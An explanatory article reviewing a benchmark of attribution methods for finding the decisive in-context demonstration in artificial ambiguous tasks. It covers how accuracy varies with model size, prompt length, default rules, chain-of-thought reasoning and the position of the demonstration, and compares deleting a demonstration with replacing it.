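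TENSE-ARTICLE and POS-TITLE have the same structure. In TENSE-ARTICLE, the label depends either on whether the verb ends in "-ing" or on whether the sentence begins with "The". In POS-TITLE, it depends either on whether the sentence contains an adjective or on whether it is in title case. The decisive demonstration has one of the two features without the other.

In LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT, the model picks one token from a short sequence. For "a a b a → b", it could be choosing the third token or the one that differs from the rest. In "k i k k", the third token is k and the one that differs is i, so the output shows which rule applies.

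In ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL, demonstrations such as "g → 3" pair keys with digits, and the target question repeats one of the keys. The model only has to find the matching line and copy its digit, without choosing between rules. Edit distance can identify that line because it is identical to the target question joined to its answer. Attribution methods should at least pass this test, but one that passes may still miss a demonstration that matters only through comparison.

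### Why a second demonstration may matter

If a model already has the exact candidate rules, the decisive demonstration is enough by itself to identify the right one in all five ambiguous tasks. For example, if the only candidate reasons for True are "like" and cities, the demonstration "like cats → True" shows that the reason is "like".

A model that has to infer the candidate rules from the prompt often needs a second demonstration. In ADD-OR-MULTIPLY, whether it needs one depends on the correct rule. If the rule is to add two letters, "vvv → vvvvv" is enough by itself, because multiplying three letters by a whole number cannot give five. If the rule is to double the letters, "vvv → vvvvvv" could also result from adding three, so the model needs to compare it with "aa → aaaa" to rule that out.

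A demonstration that excludes the competing rule may also not be enough to answer the question. "k i k k → k" shows that the model should not choose the odd one out, but the k could be the first, third or fourth token. These positions give different answers for the target question "o o o p", where the third token is o and the fourth is p. The model needs an ambiguous demonstration such as "a a b a → b" to establish the position.

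For this reason, Ye and colleagues report top-2 accuracy, which counts an attribution as correct if the decisive demonstration has one of the two highest scores. The other can belong to any demonstration, because any of the ambiguous ones can provide the comparison. Bastings and colleagues instead required both tokens of a pair to rank at the top for a perfect score, because their clue was that specific pair.

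Top-1 accuracy requires the decisive demonstration to have the highest score. Ye and colleagues justify this metric by arguing that the prompt no longer determines the rule without the decisive demonstration, whereas removing any single ambiguous one leaves the others to provide the comparison.

Shapley values support the stricter measure. Suppose the rule counts as settled once the decisive demonstration and at least one of nine ambiguous ones are present. When demonstrations are added in random order, the decisive one completes the evidence unless it comes first, so it receives 9/10 of the credit and each ambiguous one receives 1/90. With only one ambiguous demonstration, the two would receive half each, and there would be no reason to rank either higher.

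Ye and colleagues never put the decisive demonstration first in the prompt. If it came first, a model reading from left to right could identify the rule only on reaching the second demonstration, which would then seem decisive.

### Prompts, models and chance

For each task, Ye and colleagues created 360 target questions, each with its own set of demonstrations. They used prompts with 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations. In the five ambiguous tasks, each rule was correct equally often, and the decisive demonstration was equally likely to appear in any position after the first.

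With ten demonstrations, choosing at random gives a top-1 accuracy of 10% and a top-2 accuracy of 20%. These rates fall to 2% and 4% with 50 demonstrations, and to 1% and 2% with 100. The right demonstration is never placed first, so with ten demonstrations a method that always chose the last would score about 11%, slightly above chance, and one that always chose the first would score zero. For a method that is right half the time, 360 prompts give a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so small differences between methods may be due to sampling error.

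The six open-weight models were Gemma-2 in three sizes, Llama-2 in two, and Mistral-7B, ranging from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. All were pre-trained but had not been trained further as chat assistants. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each task, except for Gemma-2-27B on ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL, which it already handled well enough. The fine-tuning data contained equal numbers of prompts with 10, 50 and 100 demonstrations, and its tokens were different from those in the test prompts.

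They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α / r)BA.

Setting r = 32 limits the complexity of the change, and α = 64 sets its scale. The resulting weights stayed fixed during the test, so the model still had to get the correct rule for each prompt from the demonstrations.

The table gives the task accuracy of five fine-tuned models, not attribution accuracy. The first number is the percentage of correct answers with demonstrations, and the number in brackets is the percentage without them. Gemma-2-27B's results for ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL come from the original model.

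| Task | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL | 100.0 (10.0) | 100.0 (12.0) | 100.0 (15.0) | 100.0 (10.0) | 100.0 (10.0) |
| LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT | 99.0 (44.8) | 85.5 (50.0) | 99.8 (47.3) | 100.0 (44.8) | 99.8 (50.0) |
| ADD-OR-MULTIPLY | 100.0 (11.8) | 100.0 (12.0) | 97.3 (48.5) | 99.0 (11.8) | 100.0 (41.0) |
| VERB-OBJECT | 100.0 (0.0) | 94.8 (0.0) | 99.5 (0.0) | 100.0 (0.0) | 100.0 (0.0) |
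| TENSE-ARTICLE | 100.0 (0.0) | 100.0 (0.0) | 100.0 (50.0) | 100.0 (0.0) | 100.0 (0.0) |
| POS-TITLE | 98.0 (0.0) | 98.8 (50.0) | 97.8 (45.5) | 98.0 (0.0) | 97.0 (41.8) |

Chance is 10% for ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL and 50% for the other tasks. Because the models score low without demonstrations, Ye and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not teach the models to solve the tasks through superficial patterns.

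Since each rule is correct half the time, a model that sees only the target question cannot average more than 50% unless the question somehow gives away the rule. Scores near 50% suggest only that the question does not give it away. They don't show whether the model prefers one rule, because a model that always followed the same rule would also score 50%. Scores of 0% are even less informative. A model that answered True or False should have been right about half the time, so the model must have been producing other outputs. Removing only the decisive demonstration is a better check, and when Ye and colleagues did this, the models often followed a default rule.

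### The effects of fine-tuning and filtering

Fine-tuning makes it more likely that the model relies on the decisive demonstration. Without it, a model might apply a compound rule, miss the pattern or ignore that demonstration, and a low attribution score could then reflect the model's behaviour rather than a fault in the method. High accuracy under both rules after fine-tuning is good evidence that the decisive demonstration generally affects the answers, though not necessarily in every prompt.

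Fine-tuning may also change how a model solves the task. A model that has seen many VERB-OBJECT prompts could learn that "like" and cities are the only candidate reasons for True, so it would no longer need a second demonstration. It could also learn to find the one unusual pairing and give the opposite label, which produces the right answer in the published template. The decisive demonstration would still be the correct one to select, but the test would measure whether a method can find a demonstration that the model has learned to pick out. In ordinary use, models usually haven't had such training on the user's task.

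Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the original models. The methods showed similar patterns across tasks and models, which suggests that the comparison between methods does not depend entirely on fine-tuning. Attribution accuracy was relatively low on the tasks with linguistic rules, but this is harder to interpret, since the methods may have missed the decisive demonstration or the models may not have used it.

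Ye and colleagues also discarded prompts that a model answered incorrectly. This removes some cases in which the model failed to use the decisive demonstration, but not those in which its default rule gave the right answer. Suppose a model uses the decisive demonstration in a share u of prompts and otherwise follows a default rule that is right half the time. Its accuracy is then u + (1 − u) / 2. For Gemma-2-9B's 85.5% on LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT, u would be 0.71, and in about 17% of the prompts kept, the model would have answered correctly without using the decisive demonstration. At 99% accuracy, that share would be only about 1%, so the filter is more reliable for more accurate models.

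It also limits the test to explanations of correct answers. Finding which demonstration misled a model is a different problem, because the model may have ignored the decisive demonstration.

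## How often do the methods find the decisive demonstration?

With ten demonstrations in the prompt, erasure generally found the decisive one more often than the other methods Ye and colleagues tested. The gradient norm was usually the best of the gradient methods, and integrated gradients was the worst of them in all six tasks. No method worked well across all tasks and models.

### Erasure with ten demonstrations

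Ye and colleagues present most of these results as bar charts. For the main test with ten demonstrations, they report exact attribution accuracies only for erasure on Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model. The table lists these accuracies, along with the top-2 accuracy expected from the top-1 accuracy if erasure's misses were random.

| Task | Top-1 (%) | Top-2 (%) | Top-2 if misses were random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
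| ADD-OR-MULTIPLY | 92.2 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT | 56.0 | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| POS-TITLE | 51.1 | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| VERB-OBJECT | 50.3 | 56.1 | 55.8 |
| TENSE-ARTICLE | 50.0 | 52.5 | 55.6 |
| Chance | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

In LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT, for example, erasure ranked an ambiguous demonstration first in 44% of prompts. If the decisive demonstration were equally likely to take any of the nine remaining places, it would come second in a ninth of those prompts, or 4.9% of all prompts. That would give a top-2 accuracy of 60.9%.

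The actual top-2 figures are all within about three points of the random ones. So when erasure misses, the decisive demonstration does not usually rank second. Checking the second-ranked demonstration as well helps a user little more than checking another one at random. Ye and colleagues suggest that the misses come from prompts in which the model's default rule already gives the right answer.

They describe VERB-OBJECT, TENSE-ARTICLE and POS-TITLE as hard for every method. These tasks are hard only in a relative sense, since erasure's top-1 accuracy on them is about 50%, five times chance. That is still too low for practical use, because about half of the attributions would be wrong. LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT was hardly easier on this model, and its lead over POS-TITLE could be due to sampling error, since each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Erasure did clearly better only on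 ADD-OR-MULTIPLY.

Erasure outperforms the other methods partly because of how the test is designed. Removing the decisive demonstration makes each prompt ambiguous again, and erasure measures that change. Ye and colleagues call the result somewhat obvious, treat it mainly as a check on their design, and list the bias towards erasure among the study's limitations. In ordinary prompts, demonstrations are often interchangeable. It may also be unclear what to remove, because a real prompt may mix examples with instructions and other text instead of dividing neatly into demonstrations as the artificial prompts do.

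### The gradient methods

The gradient norm scored highest among the gradient methods in most tasks, especially in top-2 accuracy. This is surprising because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution, and because researchers proposed input × gradient and integrated gradients as improvements on it.

Ye and colleagues explain the poor performance of input × gradient by the length of the embeddings. A longer embedding tends to produce a larger dot product, so its length affects the score. But a token has the same embedding wherever it appears, and the length mostly reflects general properties such as how common the word is. In VERB-OBJECT, "cats" has the same embedding in an ambiguous demonstration as in the decisive one, so its length doesn't help identify the decisive one. Differences in length between unrelated words could also distort the ranking.

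Another possible cause is that positive and negative token scores cancel when summed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the overall pattern was the same when each demonstration received the score of its highest-scoring token instead of the sum.

Ye and colleagues suspect that, in integrated gradients, the points between the baseline and the real prompt no longer represent the same task, but this explanation is open to dispute.

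Some attribution methods frequently failed even on ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL, the simple lookup task. These failures are harder to excuse than those on the ambiguous tasks, because a model cannot get the answer from a default rule. The fine-tuned models answered every question correctly with demonstrations but at most 12% without them, so they must have taken the value from the prompt.

A method still has to find the right line, not just the right value. In a sample prompt from Ye and colleagues, the target question is "they" and the answer is 6. The demonstrations pair "they", "them" and "were" with 6, so a method that credited only the digit could select any of these three lines.

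### Edit distance and attention

Attention weights and most of the other baselines generally did poorly. Ye and colleagues call edit distance a somewhat strong baseline, but the gradient norm often beat it.

Edit distance does well when the relevant demonstration resembles the target question and its answer. ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL is the clearest case, because the distance there is zero. The baseline also benefits from receiving the correct answer along with the question.

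The published templates for the other tasks suggest that resemblance is often misleading. In the VERB-OBJECT example from the previous section, the target question is "love Rome" and the answer is False. The ambiguous demonstration "love dogs → False" is three edits away, while the decisive "like cats → True" is ten edits away. The decisive demonstration has a different verb, a different kind of object and the opposite label from the target. The templates for TENSE-ARTICLE and POS-TITLE have the same structure.

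In the ADD-OR-MULTIPLY template, "i → iii" is six edits from "aa → aaaa" but eight from the decisive "vvv → vvvvv", so edit distance would again select an ambiguous demonstration.

Edit distance also ignores meaning, so it doesn't capture that cats and dogs are both animals. On tasks like these, a method that finds the decisive demonstration must therefore respond to something other than similar spelling, though this could be another superficial cue, such as the demonstration's length.

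### Larger models

The gradient methods tended to find the decisive demonstration less often in larger models, while the models' self-reports became more accurate. Ye and colleagues conclude that a method that explains a small model well does not always explain a larger one well. This matters because researchers often test methods on small models to save computing time.

The trend is based on only three sizes of Gemma-2, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and two sizes of Llama-2. Some of the models compared also differ in more than size. For ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL, the 27-billion-parameter model was the only one without fine-tuning, so any difference between it and the smaller Gemma models may not be due to size alone.

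Ye and colleagues do not explain the decline. One candidate is that larger models are more certain of their answers, which makes the gradients very small. But this would not by itself change the ranking of the demonstrations. Suppose that only the answer and the foil have appreciable probability, and let z be the difference between their logits. The answer's probability is then q = σ(z), and its gradient with respect to a token's embedding xⱼ is

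∇ₓⱼ q = q(1 − q) ∇ₓⱼ z.

The factor q(1 − q) is 0.09 at q = 0.9 and about 0.001 at q = 0.999. Every demonstration's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the same demonstration still scores highest under the gradient norm and input × gradient. The argument does not apply to integrated gradients, because the factor changes along the path.

A larger model might use the prompt differently, for example by drawing on several ambiguous demonstrations to work out the candidate rules. Attribution accuracy cannot distinguish this from a failure of the attribution method.

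### Prompts with 50 and 100 demonstrations

On Gemma-2-2B, Ye and colleagues found that the gradient methods broadly kept their accuracy or improved as prompts grew from ten demonstrations to a hundred. Longer prompts should make the task harder, since there are more wrong demonstrations to choose from. Even constant accuracy would be an achievement, because a method that is right half the time does five times better than chance with ten demonstrations and fifty times better with a hundred.

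An earlier draft of the paper gives more detailed results for two Gemma-2 and two Llama-2 models on all six tasks, a total of 24 combinations. For each combination, Ye and colleagues calculated the correlation between top-1 accuracy and the number of demonstrations, and reported the size of the change in accuracy. Each correlation is based on only three prompt lengths, so its sign is more informative than its exact value.

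For the gradient norm, the correlation was positive in 16 combinations, with changes of 6 to 49 percentage points. It was negative in the other eight, where the change was at most 7 points. The largest improvement was for Llama-2-13B on ADD-OR-MULTIPLY.

Input × gradient was less dependable. Its correlation was positive in 10 combinations, zero in 1 and negative in 13. On Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy on POS-TITLE changed by 28 points, and the correlation was negative. The evidence that gradient methods hold up in longer prompts is therefore much stronger for the gradient norm than for input × gradient. Self-reports had a negative correlation in all 24 combinations.

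The structure of the prompts may help explain why the gradient norm did not get worse. Adding ambiguous demonstrations makes each ambiguous one easier to replace, while the decisive demonstration remains the only one of its kind. In the Shapley values from the previous section, the decisive demonstration's share of the credit rises from 90% to 99% when the prompt grows from ten demonstrations to a hundred, while each ambiguous demonstration's share falls from 1/90 to 1/9,900. The gradient norm does not calculate Shapley values, but it would have a clearer difference to detect if the model used the demonstrations in this way.

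A long real prompt may contain many useful demonstrations that each contribute a little, rather than a single decisive one. In that case, no demonstration would stand out more as the prompt grew.

### The position of the decisive demonstration

For Gemma-2-2B with ten demonstrations, the accuracy of all four methods depended somewhat on where the decisive demonstration was, but no single pattern held across tasks and methods. Erasure and the gradient norm did better in VERB-OBJECT when that demonstration was near the beginning, while integrated gradients did better in ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL when it was near the end.

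The figures for individual positions are much less precise than the overall accuracies. If 360 prompts are spread evenly over nine positions, each position has 40 prompts. For a method that is right half the time, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so only large differences between positions are reliable.

Ye and colleagues also recorded which positions received the highest scores in all six models. In some tasks, every method except input × gradient tended to give higher scores to demonstrations at the beginning or the end. The researchers point out that language models themselves are known to give more weight to information in these positions.

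This leaves two explanations for a positional preference. The attribution method may give some positions higher scores regardless of what the model used, or the model may rely more on demonstrations in those positions. In the second case, the method is correct even when it selects an ambiguous demonstration, which the test counts as an error.

Average accuracy can also hide a strong preference for one position. A method that always chose the last demonstration would score close to chance overall, but it would be right every time the decisive demonstration came last. Measuring accuracy separately for each position reveals such failures.

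### Changes to the procedure

The main pattern did not depend on fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues repeated the test on the original versions of five models, leaving out Mistral-7B, and found similar differences between tasks and between methods. Accuracy was relatively low on VERB-OBJECT, TENSE-ARTICLE and POS-TITLE.

Other ways of scoring a whole demonstration made little difference either. Ye and colleagues found the same trends when they scored each demonstration by its highest-scoring token. They also tried averaging each demonstration's token embeddings before computing the gradient norm and input × gradient. This changed the results very little, except for input × gradient on POS-TITLE.

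In the earlier draft, Ye and colleagues also compared contrastive scores with ordinary ones and found that the two gave highly consistent patterns. The foil hurt the gradient norm in the study by 葉 and colleagues, but they applied it to logits, where it can change the ranking more than with probabilities.

These checks make it less likely that the methods' ranking is an artifact of one procedure. But they all use the same artificial tasks, so they don't test whether the ranking holds for ordinary prompts.

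### When the model reasons before answering

In the tests described so far, the model answered immediately after the target question. Ye and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They used Gemma-2-27B-IT, a version of Gemma-2-27B further trained to follow instructions, and tested it only on ADD-OR-MULTIPLY, where it was highly accurate when it reasoned in steps.

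Each line of these prompts contained a word and a number instead of the repeated letters used in the main test. In the printed example, nine demonstrations turn 2 into 4, as in "saw, 2" and "saw, 4". The decisive one turns 1 into 3, which rules out doubling. The target question starts from 3, so the right answer is 5, while doubling would give 6. This format also removes the differences in length that could make the decisive demonstration easy to spot in the original task.

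The model then wrote its reasoning, followed by the answer. Ye and colleagues calculated attributions only for the answer. By then the reasoning was part of the model's input, so it could receive some of the attribution. They reported the reasoning's share but ignored it when ranking the ten demonstrations.

The table shows results for scoring each demonstration by the sum of its token scores and by its highest token score. All figures are percentages.

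| Method | Top-1, sum | Top-2, sum | Share on reasoning, sum | Top-1, highest | Top-2, highest | Share on reasoning, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 11.3 | 17.4 | 82.1 | 11.3 | 17.4 | 82.1 |
| Gradient norm | 12.4 | 37.6 | 35.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 19.2 |
| Input × gradient | 14.9 | 29.8 | 23.0 | 9.9 | 31.2 | 23.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9 | 22.7 | 42.9 | 9.9 | 22.3 | 7.5 |

Every method did worse than in the main test. Top-1 accuracy was never more than 5 points above the chance rate of 10%. Erasure, the best method without written reasoning, had a top-2 accuracy slightly below the chance rate of 20%.

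Erasure's success rate probably drops so sharply because the reasoning already contains what the model needs. For example, once the model has written that the rule is to add two and that 3 + 2 = 5, it can produce the 5 by reading its own text. Removing the decisive demonstration leaves that text in place, so the probability of the answer hardly changes. The 82.1% share that erasure gives to the reasoning fits this explanation.

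The model may still have needed the demonstration earlier to work out the rule. To trace that influence, a researcher would have to calculate attributions for the reasoning as well, especially for the step that first states the rule. Attributing only the final answer is a poor way to find the decisive demonstration, so the low scores do not show that the model ignored it.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the gradient norm remains superior in this setting. It has the higher top-2 accuracy under both ways of combining the token scores, though its lead is clearer with summed scores (37.6% against 29.8%) than with the highest token scores (33.3% against 31.2%). For top-1 accuracy with summed scores, input × gradient leads by 14.9% to 12.4%. If the test used the same 360 prompts as the main one, both figures have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

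With summed scores, the gradient norm ranked the decisive demonstration second in about 25% of prompts but first in only 12%. Random ranking would give 10% for each. The gradient norm was evidently sensitive to the decisive demonstration but often scored another one higher. A bias toward a particular position could produce this pattern, but Ye and colleagues do not break down these results by position.

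The share assigned to the reasoning is also hard to interpret. For integrated gradients, it is 42.9% with summed scores but only 7.5% with the highest token scores. A long passage of reasoning can have a large total because it contains many small scores, even if no single token scores especially highly. Neither percentage directly measures how much the model relied on its reasoning.

The drop from the main test may not be due to written reasoning alone, because the model had also undergone instruction training and the prompts used numbers instead of repeated letters. Testing the same model on the same prompts without the reasoning would isolate the effect of the reasoning.

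### Position effects in newer models

The main test used models from 2023 (Llama-2 and Mistral-7B) and 2024 (Gemma-2). The accuracies may differ in newer or larger models, since the gradient methods became less accurate as model size increased.

In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) provide related evidence on newer models, though not about demonstrations. They gave fifteen models long collections of short texts and asked which of two labels, such as positive or negative, applied to the majority. The main test used 2,000 texts, with 1,100 in the majority.

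The order of the texts affected the answer, although it should not have. For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements of the same texts. The models generally did best when the majority texts came first. Instructions to consider every text did not consistently help.

Chen and colleagues then applied a contrastive version of input × gradient to three of the models (Gemma 4 26B A4B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) on two of their five tasks, sentiment and classifying names as people or places. They added up the magnitudes of the scores within each text and compared the total with what that text would receive if all texts counted equally.

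In all three models, much of the middle of the collection received less than an equal share. Scores in the two Gemma models rose most near the end. Scores in Qwen3-4B-Instruct were highest near the beginning, with a smaller rise at the end and a narrow peak around the thousandth text.

The models' accuracy followed a similar pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was always right when the majority texts came first, but almost never when they came in the middle or last. Both Gemma models did better with the majority at the end than in the middle. This agreement suggests that the uneven scores at least partly reflect how the models used the texts, not just a flaw in the method. Chen and colleagues nevertheless treat the scores as descriptive, not as evidence of cause.

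Their study does not measure attribution accuracy, because the texts had no labels, the models did not have to infer a rule, and no single text was decisive. But it suggests that tests on newer models should vary the position of the decisive demonstration, including tests of input × gradient. Ye and colleagues found that input × gradient was the only method that did not favor the beginning or the end, but their prompts contained at most 100 demonstrations, and their scores could be negative as well as positive.

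## Why can removing the decisive demonstration leave the answer unchanged?

Without the decisive demonstration, every line left in the prompt fits both rules. The model still has to answer, and it may be biased toward one rule. Ye and colleagues removed the decisive demonstration and measured how often the fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B still answered correctly, with separate results for the prompts in which each rule was correct. The last column of the table repeats erasure's top-1 accuracy from the main test. All figures are percentages, and the zero for VERB-OBJECT comes from an earlier draft of the paper.

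| Task | Rule A | Right when A is correct | Rule B | Right when B is correct | Erasure, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT | Third token | 98.0 | Odd one out | 0.5 | 56.0 |
| VERB-OBJECT | Verb is "like" | 100.0 | Object is a city | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| TENSE-ARTICLE | Verb ends in "-ing" | 98.0 | Starts with "The" | 2.0 | 50.0 |
| POS-TITLE | Has an adjective | 68.5 | Title case | 31.5 | 51.1 |
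| ADD-OR-MULTIPLY | Multiply | 34.5 | Add | 65.5 | 92.2 |

In VERB-OBJECT, the model always answered as if the verb determined the label, even when the other rule was correct, so the verb rule is its default for this task. The defaults in LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT and TENSE-ARTICLE are nearly as strong. In POS-TITLE and ADD-OR-MULTIPLY, the model followed one rule in about two thirds of the prompts and the other in about one third. It is unclear which rule the model preferred in ADD-OR-MULTIPLY, because rule A is multiplication in the paper's task list but addition in its introductory illustration.

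The default appears only when the prompt contains some demonstrations. Without any, Gemma-2-2B evidently did not answer True or False in VERB-OBJECT. Ambiguous demonstrations were enough to establish the format and suggest a rule, and the model then chose the same rule every time. If every training prompt contained a decisive demonstration, as in the test, fine-tuning would not have removed this preference, because the model would never have had to choose without one.

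Erasure scores a demonstration by how much removing it lowers the answer's probability, so it can miss the decisive demonstration when the model's default rule gives the same answer. Suppose a model defaults to the verb rule on the VERB-OBJECT prompt, and the target question is "love Rome". If the decisive line is "like cats → True", the right answer is False. The model will still answer False without that line, so the line may score close to zero. If the line is "like cats → False", the right answer is True. Without it, the model returns to the verb rule and answers False, so the line scores highly.

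Ye and colleagues describe the resulting misses as a limitation of attribution methods. But the low score in the first case accurately measures the effect of removing the line. It is misleading only if read to mean that the line carried no evidence, or that the model would have ignored the line whatever its label.

### How many misses should default rules cause?

Ye and colleagues do not calculate how often erasure should fail if default rules are the cause, but their figures allow a rough prediction. Let a and b be the model's accuracies without the decisive demonstration when rule A and rule B are correct. Each rule is correct in half the prompts, so the share of prompts in which removal leads to a wrong answer is

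w = 1 − (a + b) / 2.

Suppose erasure always finds the decisive demonstration in these prompts and picks at random in the others. With ten demonstrations, its expected accuracies are

- **Top-1:** w + (1 − w) × 1/10
- **Top-2:** w + (1 − w) × 2/10

In four of the five tasks, a and b add up to 100%, so w is one half, and the predicted accuracy is 55% for top-1 and 60% for top-2. For LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT, where 1.5% of the answers seem to have followed neither rule, the predictions are 55.7% and 60.6%.

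This prediction doesn't depend on how strong the default is. A model that always follows rule A fails on every prompt where rule B is correct and on no others, which is half of the total. A model that follows rule A two thirds of the time fails on two thirds of the B prompts and one third of the A prompts, which is also half of the total.

Top-1 accuracy for LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT is 56.0%, almost exactly as predicted. For VERB-OBJECT, TENSE-ARTICLE and POS-TITLE, it is slightly below the prediction, at 50–51%. If the only randomness came from guessing in half of 360 prompts, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points, so a shortfall of four or five points is unlikely to be chance. Top-2 accuracy is also below the predicted 60%, most clearly for TENSE-ARTICLE, at 52.5%.

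Erasure may therefore do worse than guessing when the default rule is correct. In the templates for the three tasks with a shortfall in top-1 accuracy, the decisive demonstration has the opposite label from the answer. If the model gives some weight to how often each label appears, removing that demonstration makes the right answer slightly more likely, so the demonstration gets a negative score. Ambiguous demonstrations with the same label as the answer would then rank above it. LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT has no ambiguous demonstrations that share the answer's label, and it shows no shortfall.

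The same averages could arise if erasure performed at chance when the default was correct but sometimes failed when the default was wrong. Reporting erasure's accuracy separately for each correct rule would distinguish the two explanations.

ADD-OR-MULTIPLY does not fit the prediction. Its default is about as mixed as POS-TITLE's, yet erasure found the decisive demonstration in 92.2% of prompts. The 37-point gap is too large to be sampling error. Evidently, knowing whether the model's answer changes is not enough to predict whether erasure will succeed.

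### A changed answer and a changed probability

Accuracy without the decisive demonstration reflects only the model's top answer. Erasure uses probabilities, which can change substantially without changing the top answer.

Two hypothetical models both give the right answer a probability of 0.99 when the decisive demonstration is present. Without it, one model gives its top answer a probability of only 0.60. The other still gives its top answer 0.98, but which answer that is depends on the particular words in the prompt. Both models could follow rule A in two thirds of the ambiguous prompts, and they would then have the same accuracies in the table.

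When the preferred answer is right, removing the decisive demonstration lowers that answer's probability by 0.39 in the hesitant model and by 0.01 in the confident one. If removing an ambiguous demonstration typically changes the probability by about 0.02, erasure identifies the decisive demonstration in the hesitant model even though the answer stays the same. In the confident model, erasure identifies the decisive demonstration only when the preferred answer is wrong.

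Gemma-2-2B may behave like the hesitant model on ADD-OR-MULTIPLY and like the confident one on POS-TITLE. The published accuracies are not enough to tell, but the probabilities it gives the two answers without the decisive demonstration would be. Another possibility is that the ambiguous demonstrations' scores vary more in POS-TITLE, which would matter because the decisive demonstration has to score higher than all nine of them, not just above zero.

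The effect of a default on erasure is easier to see with log odds, which are the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. Suppose an idealised model considers only the answers that the two rules would give. Let d be the log odds of the right answer when every demonstration is ambiguous, so that d is positive if the default rule is correct. Let the decisive demonstration add a fixed amount of evidence, e. The probability of the right answer is then σ(d + e) with the demonstration and σ(d) without it, where σ is the logistic function, and the erasure score is

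S = σ(d + e) − σ(d).

Replacing the demonstration with its counterpart for the competing rule adds the same amount of evidence for that rule, so the probability becomes σ(d − e). The table shows the results for e = 8.

| Default | d | Original prompt | Demonstration removed | Demonstration replaced | Drop from removal | Drop from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the correct rule | 4 | >0.999 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
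| Favours neither rule | 0 | >0.999 | 0.500 | <0.001 | 0.500 | 0.999 |
| Favours the competing rule | −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | <0.001 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

The demonstration supplies the same evidence in every row, but removing it causes a drop more than fifty times larger in the last row than in the first. When the default already makes the right answer nearly certain, the demonstration can raise its probability only slightly, so removing the demonstration has little effect. A score based on log odds would be 8 in every row. However, that score would help only if the model added the demonstration's evidence even when the probability was already high. If the model processed the line only when it contradicted the default, removing it would not change the log odds in cases where the default was already right.

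### Deleting a demonstration and replacing it

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), a paper on tracing which parts of a network matter, distinguishes deleting information from inserting information from another input. Deletion removes the information that would tell the two inputs apart, so the rational response would be to hedge between the two possible answers. Insertion provides positive evidence for the other answer, so the model should give that answer.

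The work illustrates this with a classifier that is certain of a different label for each of two inputs. Deleting the information that separates the two inputs should give each label a probability of 0.5. Inserting the second input's information while the classifier processes the first should give the wrong label a probability of 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is modest for the deletion but infinite for the insertion.

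In VERB-OBJECT, Gemma-2-2B answered with its default rule every time the decisive demonstration was deleted. Deletion is therefore a poor test of dependence on that demonstration in the half of the prompts where it supports the default rule. Replacement should still work in those prompts. For example, even if the verb rule is the default, changing "like cats → True" to "like cats → False" should change the answer for "love Rome" from False to True.

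The main accuracy results effectively test replacement, because the two versions of a prompt differ only in the decisive demonstration's output. If c is the model's accuracy with that demonstration in place, the model must answer both versions correctly for at least a fraction 2c − 1 of the prompts, even if it never gets both versions of the same prompt wrong. For the fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, this lower bound is 96% for POS-TITLE, 98% for LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT and 100% for the other three ambiguous tasks. Replacement would therefore flip the answer in nearly every prompt, whereas deletion makes it wrong in only about half.

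Such dependence on the line's output does not show that the model used the original line as an ideal reasoner would. A model could follow the procedure "apply the verb rule unless a demonstration contradicts it". It would be right under both rules, and replacing the line would flip its answers. But when the decisive line agrees with the verb rule, it merely fails to trigger the exception. Whether this counts as using the line depends on what "use" means, since the model checked the line but had no need to act on it.

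Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested replacement directly, in a less favourable setting. They used two tasks and four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. In Operator Induction, the model must infer an arithmetic operation from examples. In Fake Word Inference, it must learn invented names for real things, such as "blimontar glemorax" for a red hat. Without demonstrations, the models did no better than chance. Jiao and colleagues then replaced one demonstration's output with the output a different rule would give, while the other demonstrations still supported the correct rule.

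Altering one demonstration to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 in Operator Induction. Accuracy still fell when the prompt also contained seven correct demonstrations. Among the Operator Induction answers that changed from right to wrong, 81% in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B followed the altered demonstration's rule. Deleting one of several interchangeable demonstrations is unlikely to have such an effect.

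Replacement should have a stronger effect in the prompts that Ye and colleagues used, since the ambiguous demonstrations there fit the new rule as well as the old one and so are not evidence against it. However, Jiao and colleagues found that identical changes had different effects in different positions, so replacement does not remove the problem of position. An experimenter also needs to know the competing rule to write the replacement, which is easy in an artificial task but often impossible in an ordinary prompt.

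Their internal measurements also show why an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a demonstration had no effect. They asked the models to name the operation and tracked the two rules through the layers with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states into output probabilities. In the last layer they show, altering one demonstration lowered the average probability of the correct rule from 0.532 to 0.393 and raised that of the other rule from 0.000 to 0.221. The correct rule was still more probable on average, but the altered demonstration had clearly affected the computation. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states also detected both rules, most clearly in the early and middle layers.

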